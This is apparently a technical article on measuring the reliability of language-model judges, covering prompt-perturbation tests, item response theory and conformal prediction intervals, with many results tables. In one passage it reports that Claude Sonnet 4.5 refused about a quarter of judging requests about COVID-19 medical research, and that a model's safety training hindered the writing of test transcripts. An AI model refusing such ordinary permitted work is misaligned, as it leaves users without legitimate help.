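| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Changed on an identical prompt | Changed by must-hold edits | Lowered by must-change edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
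| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Of the three judges tested on MT-Bench, Gemma was the most stable under must-hold edits, but it was also the least accurate and missed the most damage, so choosing by stability alone would have selected the worst judge. On GSM8K, Gemma had an accuracy of 90.8% but marked down only 9.2% of the damaged solutions. A judge that approves nearly everything can produce both results if most of the original solutions are correct.

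The detection rates may be too high or too low. In the MT-Bench audit of DeepSeek, a must-hold edit counted as changing a rating only if the rating moved by more than one point, but any fall counted as detecting damage, so some of those falls may have been chance. A mathematics solution can also lose its last line and still be correct, so some apparent misses may be correct judgments. Detection rates also depend on which model writes the damaging edits. When Qwen 3.8 Max replaced Kimi K3 as the writer, DeepSeek's detection rate on GSM8K fell from 67.6% to 48.6%. Across all the tests, switching the writer moved detection rates by 7.5 points on average and must-hold results by only 0.5. Detection rates are therefore comparable only between judges that saw the same edits.

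Must-change edits are also harder to use with pairwise choices. If Answer B is much better than Answer A, B can still be the better answer after losing a sentence.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, increase the damage in steps and check whether accuracy falls. They fit a straight line,

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{noise} + \text{error}$$

and test whether the slope $\beta_1$ is significantly below zero. The model was GPT-5 mini, with 20 labelled examples in the prompt and five runs at each noise level. On four sets of reviews and financial news, misspelling and deleting words lowered accuracy every time. On tables of numbers, random noise significantly lowered performance in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks.

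Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat line as a warning that the model may be relying on memorised or superficial cues. That is possible, but a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, and the noise affected only the numeric columns. In a follow-up on clean data, median accuracy was 61.8% for the tasks with flat lines and 69.1% for the others, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The model was also predicting labels, which is a different task from grading an answer against a rubric. The method is worth using for judges, but a flat line is too weak a signal to reject a judge without further investigation.

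### When a paraphrase becomes a different test

Suppose a user rewords criterion 3 in the jacket example from "adds nothing that the policy lacks" to "contains nothing false". The new wording seems similar but changes the rule. The answer "You can have store credit if you bring your receipt" fails the original criterion because the policy never mentions a receipt, but it might pass the new one. A judge could therefore apply both versions correctly and reach different verdicts.

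In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by ruling out full paraphrases. They regard a reworded or reordered prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, so they limit their edits to typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. This makes a changed rating easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether scores are comparable when two teams write their own prompts for the same criterion, which many users care about. Those prompts will differ by far more than these small edits.

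Even replacing a word with a synonym can change a prompt's meaning. In a prompt that asked for ratings of coherence and four other qualities, one substitution replaced "consistent" with "coherent". This might have made the prompt's general wording harder to distinguish from one of its criteria.

Bellibatlu and colleagues made a plainer mistake in the first version of JudgeSense, which they later withdrew. One prompt asked whether a response contained errors while the others asked whether it was accurate, so "YES" had opposite meanings. A judge that answered both correctly was counted as inconsistent. If one prompt in five has this fault, it affects four of the ten possible pairs, so a perfectly steady judge will agree with itself on only 60% of the pairs. In SPUQ, one such prompt among five paraphrases would limit a perfectly steady judge's confidence to 0.8. The fault was noticeable because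 every judge showed almost the same rate of disagreement, whereas real instability would vary from one judge to another.

Faulty must-change edits also make judges look worse than they are. If 20 of 100 "damaged" answers are no worse than the originals, a perfect judge will seem to miss 20% of the damage. Edits can also be too small. A paraphrase that differs from the original only by a comma will change few verdicts and make almost any judge look stable.

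### Ways to check an edit

Swapping two answers needs no check, because their content stays the same. Most other edits do, and researchers use four kinds of check.

A similarity filter rejects a paraphrase if its text is too far from the original. This can catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it can miss one that reverses the meaning, since "answer YES if it is correct" and "answer NO if it is correct" differ by only one word. Subasic and colleagues also found no clear link between prompt similarity and agreement, which is another reason not to rely on the filter.

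A structural audit checks specific features of each prompt. The rebuilt JudgeSense has 20 prompts, and a script confirms that any two prompts for the same task request the same labels, give them the same meaning, name the same criterion and are not near-duplicates. This audit would have caught the YES/NO mistake. It cannot establish whether two prompts set the same standard, and nobody scored the 40 prompt pairs for equivalence before the release.

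In automatic validation, another language model checks whether the edit worked. MAWILE lets the user choose separate models to write the edits, check them and act as the judge, which matters because a model may not notice its own mistakes. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when Gemini raised safety errors, GPT-4o mini checked its own edits instead. Bellibatlu and colleagues threw out a unanimous approval because their validators had consulted the code that generated the prompts instead of judging the prompts as shown.

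Human review is the most direct check, and how much it finds depends on the task. Dev and colleagues accepted all the edits for three benchmarks. For AgentHarm, which consists of records of AI agents at work, they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with writing one. Instructions are much less work to review than answers, since a user needs only a few paraphrases for the whole dataset.

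An edit can also affect whether the judge gives a usable verdict. On one JudgeSense task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable responses to 32.7% of prompts in one of the two sets of wordings and 12.2% in the other. Some of the prompts hadn't told it to reply with only a single letter. It also refused about a quarter of the requests, which concerned medical research on COVID-19. Counting the unreadable responses and refusals as changes of opinion would have greatly exaggerated its sensitivity to wording.

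### What the edits reveal about judges

The table shows how much the judges' agreement in JudgeSense fell when prompts were reworded, beyond the disagreement they already showed on identical prompts. The figures are averages over the judges with reliable results on JudgeSense's 880 items.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1–5 | 18.1 points |
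| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the difference comes from the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most disagreements were by one point on the rating scale. A two-way verdict can hide the same instability, because a judge's confidence can drop from high to marginal without changing its answer.

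Recent judges vary widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0. After the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models.

Choi and colleagues measure sensitivity differently. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the answers under evaluation take the place of students, and versions of the prompt take the place of questions:

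$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The left side is the probability that answer $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ with prompt version $p$. The answer's underlying quality is $\theta_j$, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which this probability reaches one half. A larger $\alpha_p$ means the prompt separates good answers from bad ones more sharply.

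After fitting the model, the researchers calculate the variance in estimated quality among answers that received the same rating. For each version of the prompt, they average this variance over the ratings. They then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The result, $C_V$, should be below 0.1. If the four versions have average variances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, $C_V$ is 0.07, which passes. If the averages are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, $C_V$ is 0.19, which fails. A second measure, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to estimation error, and it should be above 0.7.

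None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o had a $C_V$ of 0.05 or 0.06 on three criteria but 0.29 on coherence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's $C_V$ ranged from 0.03 for helpfulness to 1.08 for complexity on the same set of answers. No judge met the limit when rating images. More detailed criteria often helped, and adding a request to reason reduced GPT-4o's $C_V$ for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01. But the same request made GPT-4o mini less stable on all five criteria.

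Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised GPT-4o's $\rho$ for naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. This finding and the coherence result from JudgeSense suggest that a finer scale separates answers better but gives rewording more chances to change the rating.

$C_V$ also does not detect a uniform shift in ratings. If a typo raised every rating by one point without any reaching the top of the scale, the same answers would still share a rating and $C_V$ would be zero. A user who compares scores with a fixed pass mark should therefore also check the average change in rating.

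The results from Dev and colleagues show why repeats of the original prompt matter. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, changing the graded text but not the instructions. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected label.

| Graded text | Student essays, scored 1–6 (Persuade) | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Security misuse (FORTRESS) |
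|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| New spacing or indentation, average of three tests | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does, but formatting scored well below both identical copies and paraphrases on only one of the three benchmarks, harmful content. On the essays, formatting changes scored slightly better than identical copies, so they can't explain the low figure. The scores come from samples of about ten items. They also mix accuracy with stability, because they compare each verdict with an expected label instead of the judge's own earlier verdict.

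The order of criteria in a rubric deserves more attention than it usually gets. When Hassell and colleagues audited DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MT-Bench, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of the ratings, more than any other edit that should have left them unchanged. Repeating identical prompts changed 4.0%. Reordering lowered one answer's rating from 9.5 to 2.0.

### A procedure for a new judge

The following sequence begins with the cheapest tests and suits a judge that gives ratings.

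1. Collect at least 100 items that resemble the judge's real work, and run the original prompt twice on each. Use the software that will run the judge in practice. On coherence, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself 99.8% of the time through a direct connection but only 68.4% inside an agent program. If agreement is below 90%, make the judge more repeatable before going further.
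2. Reorder the criteria, then separately change the line breaks. For pairwise choices, swap the answers as well.
3. Write five paraphrases of the instructions and rubric. Ask two people to apply each one to a few borderline answers, and discard any that would change their own verdicts.
4. Make three damaged versions of each answer that the judge didn't already give the lowest rating. Remove something essential in one, add an unsupported claim in another, and add an unmet request to the question in the last. Have a person check a sample.

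This takes up to 12 calls per item, or 1,200 for 100 items. If an edit changes 10% of the ratings, the margin of error on that 10% is about 6 percentage points with 100 items and 4 with 250. With 10 items it is about 19, which is too wide to be useful.

Changing one thing at a time lets the user report each source of sensitivity separately. The must-hold results for 100 answers might look like this:

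| Source | Ratings changed | Excess over identical prompts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | 4 | – | 0.0 |
| Line breaks | 5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Order of criteria | 16 | 12 | −0.1 |
| Paraphrases, average of five | 11 | 7 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase with the most changes | 20 | 16 | +0.2 |

Refusals and unreadable responses should have their own column. For the damaged answers, the table should show how many ratings fell after each kind of damage, next to how many fell when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Adding up the amounts by which each count exceeds the repeat count would be misleading, because the same borderline answers often change under several edits.

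In this example the order of criteria has a clear effect, so the user might average the ratings over several orders. The paraphrase that changed 20 ratings needs checking before the user attributes those changes to the judge. Nearly all of the 20 ratings rose, which suggests that the paraphrase sets a lower standard than the original. The user could also run it on a second judge, where a similar rise would point to the paraphrase as the cause.

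## Turning a rating into an interval with conformal prediction

Comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings can reveal a constant bias that paraphrasing the prompt cannot. Conformal prediction uses such a comparison to put an interval around each new rating. With a target coverage of 90%, about nine intervals in ten should contain the reference label.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for the most common version, split conformal prediction. The name comes from keeping the items that set the interval separate from any items that trained or tuned the model. For a judge that gives ratings, there are four steps:

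1. Collect $n$ items with reference labels that played no part in writing the judge's prompt. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the judge on each item and calculate a nonconformity score, which says how badly the label fits the judge's output. The simplest choice is the residual, $s_i = |\hat y_i - y_i|$, where $\hat y_i$ is the judge's rating and $y_i$ is the label.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
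4. For a new item with rating $\hat y$, return the interval $[\hat y - \hat q,\ \hat y + \hat q]$.

Suppose the clothing shop has human labels for 19 chatbot answers and wants 90% coverage, so $\alpha = 0.10$. The labels are whole numbers from 1 to 5, but the judge's rating is an average of those numbers weighted by their token probabilities, so it can fall between them. The rank is $\lceil 20 \times 0.90 \rceil = 18$. If the five largest residuals are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.2, the 18th smallest of the 19 is 1.3. A new answer rated 4 then gets the interval from 2.7 to 5.3, which contains the labels 3, 4 and 5.

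If the new answer is Answer A from the jacket example, this interval misses the human label, which is 2. A 90% target allows about one such miss in ten, and the intervals don't show which items are misses.

A judge that returns only whole numbers tends to get wider intervals because many of its residuals are tied. Suppose ten of its 19 residuals are 0, six are 1 and three are 2. A threshold of 1 would cover only 16 of the 19 items, so the threshold rises to 2, the 18th smallest residual, and a rating of 4 gets the labels 2 to 5. If token probabilities are available, using the probability-weighted average rating avoids most of these ties.

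### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that calibration and new items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Items drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. The shop would violate this assumption if it calibrated on questions about returns and then used the judge on questions about deliveries.

The proof is short. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the calibration residuals and $s_{n+1}$ the residual of the new item, which nobody can calculate yet because the label is unknown. Assume for now that no two residuals are equal. Under exchangeability, the new residual is equally likely to take any place in the combined order of $n+1$ residuals. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$. Being among the $k$ smallest is the same as being no larger than the $k$th smallest calibration residual,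 which is $\hat q$ when $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. And the label lies inside the interval exactly when the new residual is at most $\hat q$. So

$$P(y_{n+1} \in [\hat y_{n+1} - \hat q,\ \hat y_{n+1} + \hat q]) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the shop's case this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Rounding up can push coverage above the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it further.

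The formula uses $n+1$ because the new item is ranked along with the $n$ labeled ones. With very few labels, the required rank may exceed the number of residuals. For example, with eight labeled items and $\alpha = 0.10$, the rank is $\lceil 9 \times 0.9 \rceil = 9$, but there are only eight residuals, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is the whole scale.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the judge. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets are then too large to be useful. A judge that always rates two points too high would have a residual of 2 on every item, and a rating of 4 would get an interval from 2 to 6. That interval contains the label but is wider than necessary, because subtracting 2 from the rating would give the label exactly.

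The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets and new items the user might have drawn, so coverage may be below 90% for some kinds of answers.

### Fitting the interval to the item

With a single threshold, every rating gets an interval of the same length, $2\hat q$. Suppose the judge is never more than 0.5 points off on half the shop's answers, which are easy to grade, but makes much larger errors on the other half. A threshold that covers 90% of all items will cover every easy item and only 80% of the hard ones. The intervals are therefore too wide for the easy items and too narrow for the hard ones.

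Judges seem to have this problem. Sheng and colleagues tested whether the size of a linear model's errors depended on the judge's logits, which here are the log probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" when the judge writes its rating. It did for all three judges and all four criteria on two sets of summaries. A judge that puts 95% of its probability on "4" and a judge that splits it between "2" and "4" might both write a 4, but their logits differ, and a statistical model can learn how human labels vary with the logits.

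Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) learns the lower and upper ends of the interval separately. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, first fit two models on a training set. For 90% coverage, one predicts the 5th percentile of the label and the other the 95th. Each model minimises a penalty that weights estimates that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for an estimate one point too low and 0.05 for an estimate one point too high, so the average penalty is smallest when about 5% of labels exceed the estimate.

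These percentiles are only estimates, so the method corrects them on a separate calibration set. If $\hat t_{lo}(x)$ and $\hat t_{hi}(x)$ are the predicted ends for an item with logits $x$, the nonconformity score is

$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat t_{lo}(x) - y,\ \ y - \hat t_{hi}(x)\}$$

The score is the distance from the label to the nearer end of the predicted interval, positive if the label is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. For predicted ends of 2.1 and 3.4, a label of 4 scores 0.6 and a label of 3 scores −0.4. The threshold $\hat q$ comes from the same rank as before, and the final interval is $[\hat t_{lo}(x) - \hat q,\ \hat t_{hi}(x) + \hat q]$. If the predicted intervals were too wide, $\hat q$ is negative and they shrink.

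Since the models predict the human label directly, the interval need not be centred on the judge's rating. For Answer A, they might have learned that the judge usually rates too high when the logits have this pattern, and predict ends of 1.8 and 3.9. Widening the interval by $\hat q = 0.2$ at each end gives 1.6 to 4.1, which includes the human label of 2. For an easier answer, predicted ends of 4.5 and 4.9 would become 4.3 and 5.1, and the only possible label in that interval is 5. In a simulation with uneven errors, Romano and colleagues found that intervals averaged 2.91 in length with the fixed residual and 1.99 with CQR, with coverage of about 91% for both.

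Guha, Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*, estimate the whole distribution of the label instead of two percentiles. Their method, R2CCP, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of labels into equal bins. Guha and colleagues used 50.
2. Train a neural network to give each bin a probability, based on features of the item. For a judge, the features are the logits.
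3. Join the probabilities with straight lines to form a curve over the whole range.
4. On the calibration set, record the height of the curve at each true label. Set the threshold at the height that about 10% of these labels fall below.
5. For a new item, keep every value where the curve is at least as high as the threshold.

A standard classifier would ignore the order of the bins. If the label is 4, it would treat probability on 3.9 as no better than probability on 1. R2CCP instead trains the network to minimise

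$$\sum_k |y - \hat y_k|^{p}\, q(\hat y_k \mid x) - \tau H(q)$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the middle of bin $k$ and $q(\hat y_k \mid x)$ is its probability. The sum charges more for probability that lies further from the label. $H$ is the entropy, and subtracting it discourages the network from putting everything on one bin. The constants $p$ and $\tau$ were 0.5 and 0.2 in all the experiments.

The curve can have two peaks, for example when raters tend to give a certain kind of answer either a 1 or a 3. R2CCP can then return two short intervals, while CQR has to return one long one. Sheng and colleagues merged such intervals because a single range is easier to interpret, so 1 to 1.35 and 2.02 to 3.1 became 1 to 3.1. Merging makes the intervals wider than the original method requires.

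Unlike SPUQ, CQR and R2CCP need no extra calls to the judge. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CQR ran in under a second and R2CCP in about nine seconds. But both need labelled training items that are separate from the calibration set. If the same items were used for both, the model would fit the calibration items unusually well, so the threshold would be too small and the guarantee would fail. As Sheng and colleagues apply them, both methods also need the judge's token probabilities, which many providers withhold, whereas the fixed residual needs only the judge's rating.

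### Results on SummEval

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judges. All three expose their logits, but none is close to the best models of late 2026. The researchers gave the judges two kinds of prompt. G-Eval gives the judge a criterion and a list of evaluation steps. SocREval, which they used only for reasoning tasks, asks the judge to write its own answer first, then analyse and rate the answer under evaluation.

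The largest dataset was SummEval, with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency with the article, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the label was the average of their ratings. There were also 1,400 summaries of dialogues and four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each. The researchers randomly split each dataset into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated this with 30 seeds. The target coverage was 90%.

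Seven of the methods produce continuous intervals. Besides CQR and R2CCP, they include an asymmetric CQR that corrects the two ends separately. CHR estimates a histogram of likely labels and takes the shortest run of bars with enough probability. LVD gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new one. The two boosted methods use a further model to adjust the nonconformity scores so that intervals become narrower. These are the average widths for GPT-4o mini on SummEval, with coverage in brackets:

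| Method | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 1.15 (94.2%) | 2.87 (93.2%) | 1.44 (92.9%) | 2.09 (90.9%) |
| Asymmetric CQR | 1.25 (95.0%) | 2.91 (93.8%) | 1.60 (93.8%) | 2.13 (91.4%) |
| CHR | 0.67 (89.0%) | 2.41 (83.0%) | 0.94 (88.9%) | 1.74 (82.6%) |
| LVD | 1.01 (92.4%) | 2.73 (89.8%) | 1.11 (90.6%) | 2.02 (89.6%) |
| Boosted CQR | 1.01 (87.8%) | 2.73 (87.8%) | 1.54 (88.7%) | 2.00 (87.4%) |
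| Boosted LCP | 0.76 (89.2%) | 2.67 (87.3%) | 0.92 (89.2%) | 1.91 (87.2%) |
| R2CCP | 0.69 (90.9%) | 2.62 (89.6%) | 0.92 (89.4%) | 1.97 (89.7%) |

R2CCP best balances coverage and interval width. Its coverage is within a point of the target on every criterion, and its intervals are narrower than those of CQR and LVD. CQR covers more than it needs to, and its intervals are wider as a result, most clearly on consistency, where they are two-thirds wider than R2CCP's.

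CHR's intervals are narrower still on three of the criteria, but their coverage falls as low as 82.6%. Random splits of one dataset satisfy exchangeability, and a calibration half of 800 items is large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is that the software fitted the histogram and set the threshold on overlapping items. Coverage also fell short for most methods on the small reasoning datasets, and the shortfall was often much larger for the two ordinal methods, which build a set outwards from the judge's most probable rating.

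None of the nine methods compared is the plain fixed residual, so the results don't show how much narrower the intervals become when the logits are modelled. On fluency and consistency, where all the intervals are fairly narrow, the fixed residual might do nearly as well.

Coverage also varied around these averages from split to split. For R2CCP on coherence, the standard deviation of coverage across the 30 splits was 3.1 percentage points. A user has only one calibration set, so they could easily end up with coverage of 87% or 93%.

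### Rounding to possible labels

An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 is awkward when labels are whole numbers. Sheng and colleagues propose boundary adjustment, which moves each end to a possible label. Shrinking the interval leaves only the label 3, and expanding it gives 2 to 4.

According to their theorem, shrinking the interval preserves the guarantee of at least $1-\alpha$ coverage, because the parts removed contain no possible labels, and expanding it raises coverage above $1-\alpha$, because it now includes labels it previously missed. The second claim is slightly too strong, because coverage stays the same if no item has a label at the added values. It is safer to say that expanding never lowers coverage.

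In the experiments, each end of an interval moved to the nearest possible label. SummEval labels are averages of three whole numbers, so they are a third of a point apart, and an interval from 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5. Some ends move inwards and some outwards, so the average width hardly changes. The adjustment can raise coverage but not lower it, because an end that moves outwards takes in a label that was just outside the interval, and an end that moves inwards crosses a gap with no labels in it.

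Adjustment raised coverage substantially because many of the misses were close. For GPT-4o mini with R2CCP, coverage rose from 89.6% to 92.8% on coherence and from 89.7% to 93.4% on relevance, with no change in interval width to two decimal places. With Boosted CQR, coverage on fluency rose from 88.7% to 94.4%. But adjustment doesn't always fix a method that falls well short. CHR reached only 87.8% on coherence after adjustment.

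Sheng and colleagues report that coverage improved in every setting. This is partly guaranteed, because moving each end of an interval to the nearest label cannot reduce coverage. If the intervals already reach the target coverage on held-out items, moving both ends inward to the nearest label is better because it narrows the intervals without losing any labels. An interval such as 3.2 to 3.8 on a whole-number scale is an exception, because it contains no label and has to expand.

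### Midpoints as corrected ratings

The middle of the interval can replace the judge's own rating. Sheng and colleagues compared R2CCP midpoints with the raw rating and with the average weighted by token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini on SummEval, they measured the mean squared error against the human label and the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the summaries in the same order as the human raters:

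| Criterion | Squared error: raw | Weighted | Midpoint | Rank correlation: raw | Weighted | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.674 | 1.548 | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.455 |
| Coherence | 1.729 | 1.643 | 0.791 | 0.446 | 0.514 | 0.512 |
| Fluency | 3.907 | 3.412 | 0.442 | 0.219 | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| Relevance | 1.009 | 0.865 | 0.418 | 0.512 | 0.567 | 0.546 |

On fluency, the squared error fell by 89%, from 3.907 to 0.442. The rank correlation rose from 0.219 to 0.330, but the weighted average reached 0.319 without human labels. On the other three criteria, the midpoint ranked the summaries slightly worse than the weighted average did.

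Removing a bias would produce this pattern. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so a judge that rates summaries two points too low on average has a mean squared error of at least 4. Adding two points to every rating removes that 4 and leaves the order unchanged. Midpoints can therefore be very useful for comparing ratings with a fixed pass mark, but they do little to show which of two summaries is better.

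The comparison also favours the midpoints because they use human labels for half the dataset, while the raw rating and the weighted average use none. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary regression fitted to the same labels, or the judge's rating minus its average error. Sheng and colleagues tested neither, and either might produce most of the same improvement.

On the four reasoning datasets, the R2CCP midpoint had a higher average absolute error than the raw rating in 18 of 24 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, with three judges and two kinds of prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with SocREval on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the error rose from 0.65 to 1.06. Small calibration sets are one likely cause. Another may be that solutions to mathematics problems tend to be either right or wrong. If the plausible labels are 1 and 5, the merged interval runs from 1 to 5 and its midpoint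 is 3, which is a poor estimate whether the solution is right or wrong.

### Showing the judge its interval

A judge might correct its rating if given an interval that probably contains the human label. Sheng and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the reasoning datasets. After the judge rated an item, they gave it the R2CCP interval in a second prompt, told it that the expert's rating had about a 90% chance of falling inside, and asked for a final rating. For each dataset, they used the best intervals from the 30 runs.

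The ratings' squared error hardly changed, going from 0.860 to 0.850 on GSM8K and from 1.371 to 1.381 on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The largest improvement was from 0.684 to 0.658.

When the original rating was already inside the interval, the judge usually kept it and became more confident, which did not always help. In one example, the human label was 1, the judge's rating was 2 and the interval ran from 1 to 3. After seeing the interval, the judge still chose 2, and its weighted average moved away from the human label, from 1.65 to 2.04.

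When the rating was outside the interval, the judge often left it unchanged. It kept a 4 for several summaries whose intervals started at 4.33 or 4.67, and in one response it wrote that 4 was within the interval from 4.67 to 5. Sheng and colleagues attribute much of this to the scale, because the judge could give only whole numbers and treated a 5 as too high. When fractions were allowed, it often moved the rating to the nearest end of the interval, but a user can make that adjustment with one line of code and no second call to the judge. Newer judges might make better use of the interval, though the midpoint results suggest that correcting the rating outside the judge is simpler when there are enough labels.

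### Merging intervals from several judges

Different judges give different conformal intervals for the same item. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) merges these intervals in two stages. The first stage takes a weighted average of the lower ends and a weighted average of the upper ends. More reliable judges should get more weight. Liu bases the weights on each judge's past agreement with the others but gives no formula for them.

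Averaging valid intervals does not guarantee 90% coverage, so the second stage calibrates again on a separate set of labelled items. If the merged interval is $[L, U]$, the nonconformity score is $\max(L - y,\ y - U)$, as in CQR. The threshold from these scores widens or narrows the merged interval. Since the merging rule is fixed before this calibration, the earlier proof still applies, and the final interval has at least 90% coverage.

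Suppose three judges give Answer A the intervals 2.7 to 5, 2 to 4 and 1.6 to 3.6. Averaging the endpoints with equal weights gives a merged interval of 2.1 to 4.2. A threshold of 0.3 expands it to 1.8 to 4.5, which includes the human label of 2. The union of the three intervals would be 1.6 to 5, and their intersection would be 2.7 to 3.6, which misses the label.

Liu used the same datasets, judges and conformal methods as Sheng and colleagues. Of the items, 40% were for calibrating the individual judges, 10% for the second calibration and 50% for testing. The next table compares the merged intervals with the single judges' intervals in two cases, before boundary adjustment. CosmosQA is one of the reasoning datasets. The row of plain averages gives the mean of the three rows above it.

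| Judge | R2CCP on coherence: width (coverage) | CHR on CosmosQA: width (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.62 (89.6%) | 2.54 (73.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.30 (90.1%) | 2.66 (76.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.44 (89.5%) | 2.44 (72.7%) |
| Plain average of the three rows | 2.45 (89.8%) | 2.55 (74.1%) |
| Merged intervals | 2.44 (89.8%) | 2.54 (74.0%) |

Merging several judges' results protects a user from having picked the worst judge, but on CosmosQA and coherence it was no better than using the best one. On CosmosQA, DeepSeek alone reached 76.5%, compared with 74.0% for the merged version and 72.7% for Qwen. On coherence, DeepSeek had both narrower intervals and higher coverage than the merged version. Liu nevertheless concludes that several judges give more stable intervals than one, and cites the CosmosQA improvement over Qwen.

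The 74.0% coverage is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which guarantees at least 90%. The second calibration is meant to correct such shortfalls, and if it had worked, the merged CHR intervals would have been much wider than the originals. Instead, their width and coverage are almost exactly the averages of the single-judge figures. Liu's single-judge results also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, even though the calibration share fell from 50% to 40%. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well the two-stage method works.

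The idea is sound, and the second calibration would make the guarantee valid for any fixed way of merging. How much merging narrows the intervals depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If one judge is too generous where another is too harsh, their average can be closer to the human label than either rating. Averaging will not help much if they make the same errors, as the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study often did. Three judges also need three times as many calls as one, so a user should first check on held-out items that the merged intervals are narrower than the best single judge's at the same coverage.

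## Collecting calibration labels and keeping the guarantee valid

Human labels are the main cost of conformal prediction, and the coverage guarantee holds only while new items resemble the labelled ones. Before relying on the intervals, a user needs to know how many labels are enough and which changes make those labels out of date.

### How many labels to collect

The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets. If no two nonconformity scores are equal, the coverage that one set of $n$ items gives on future items follows a Beta distribution:

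$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

To see why, replace each score with the share of all possible items that score lower. These shares fall evenly between 0 and 1 however good or bad the judge is. The threshold is the $k$th smallest score, and the $k$th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 has exactly this distribution. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, and its standard deviation is

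$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

With 100 labels and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 91. The distribution is then Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of 0.030. With 1,000 labels, the standard deviation is 0.009.

| Labels | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 points | 11% |
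| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 6% |
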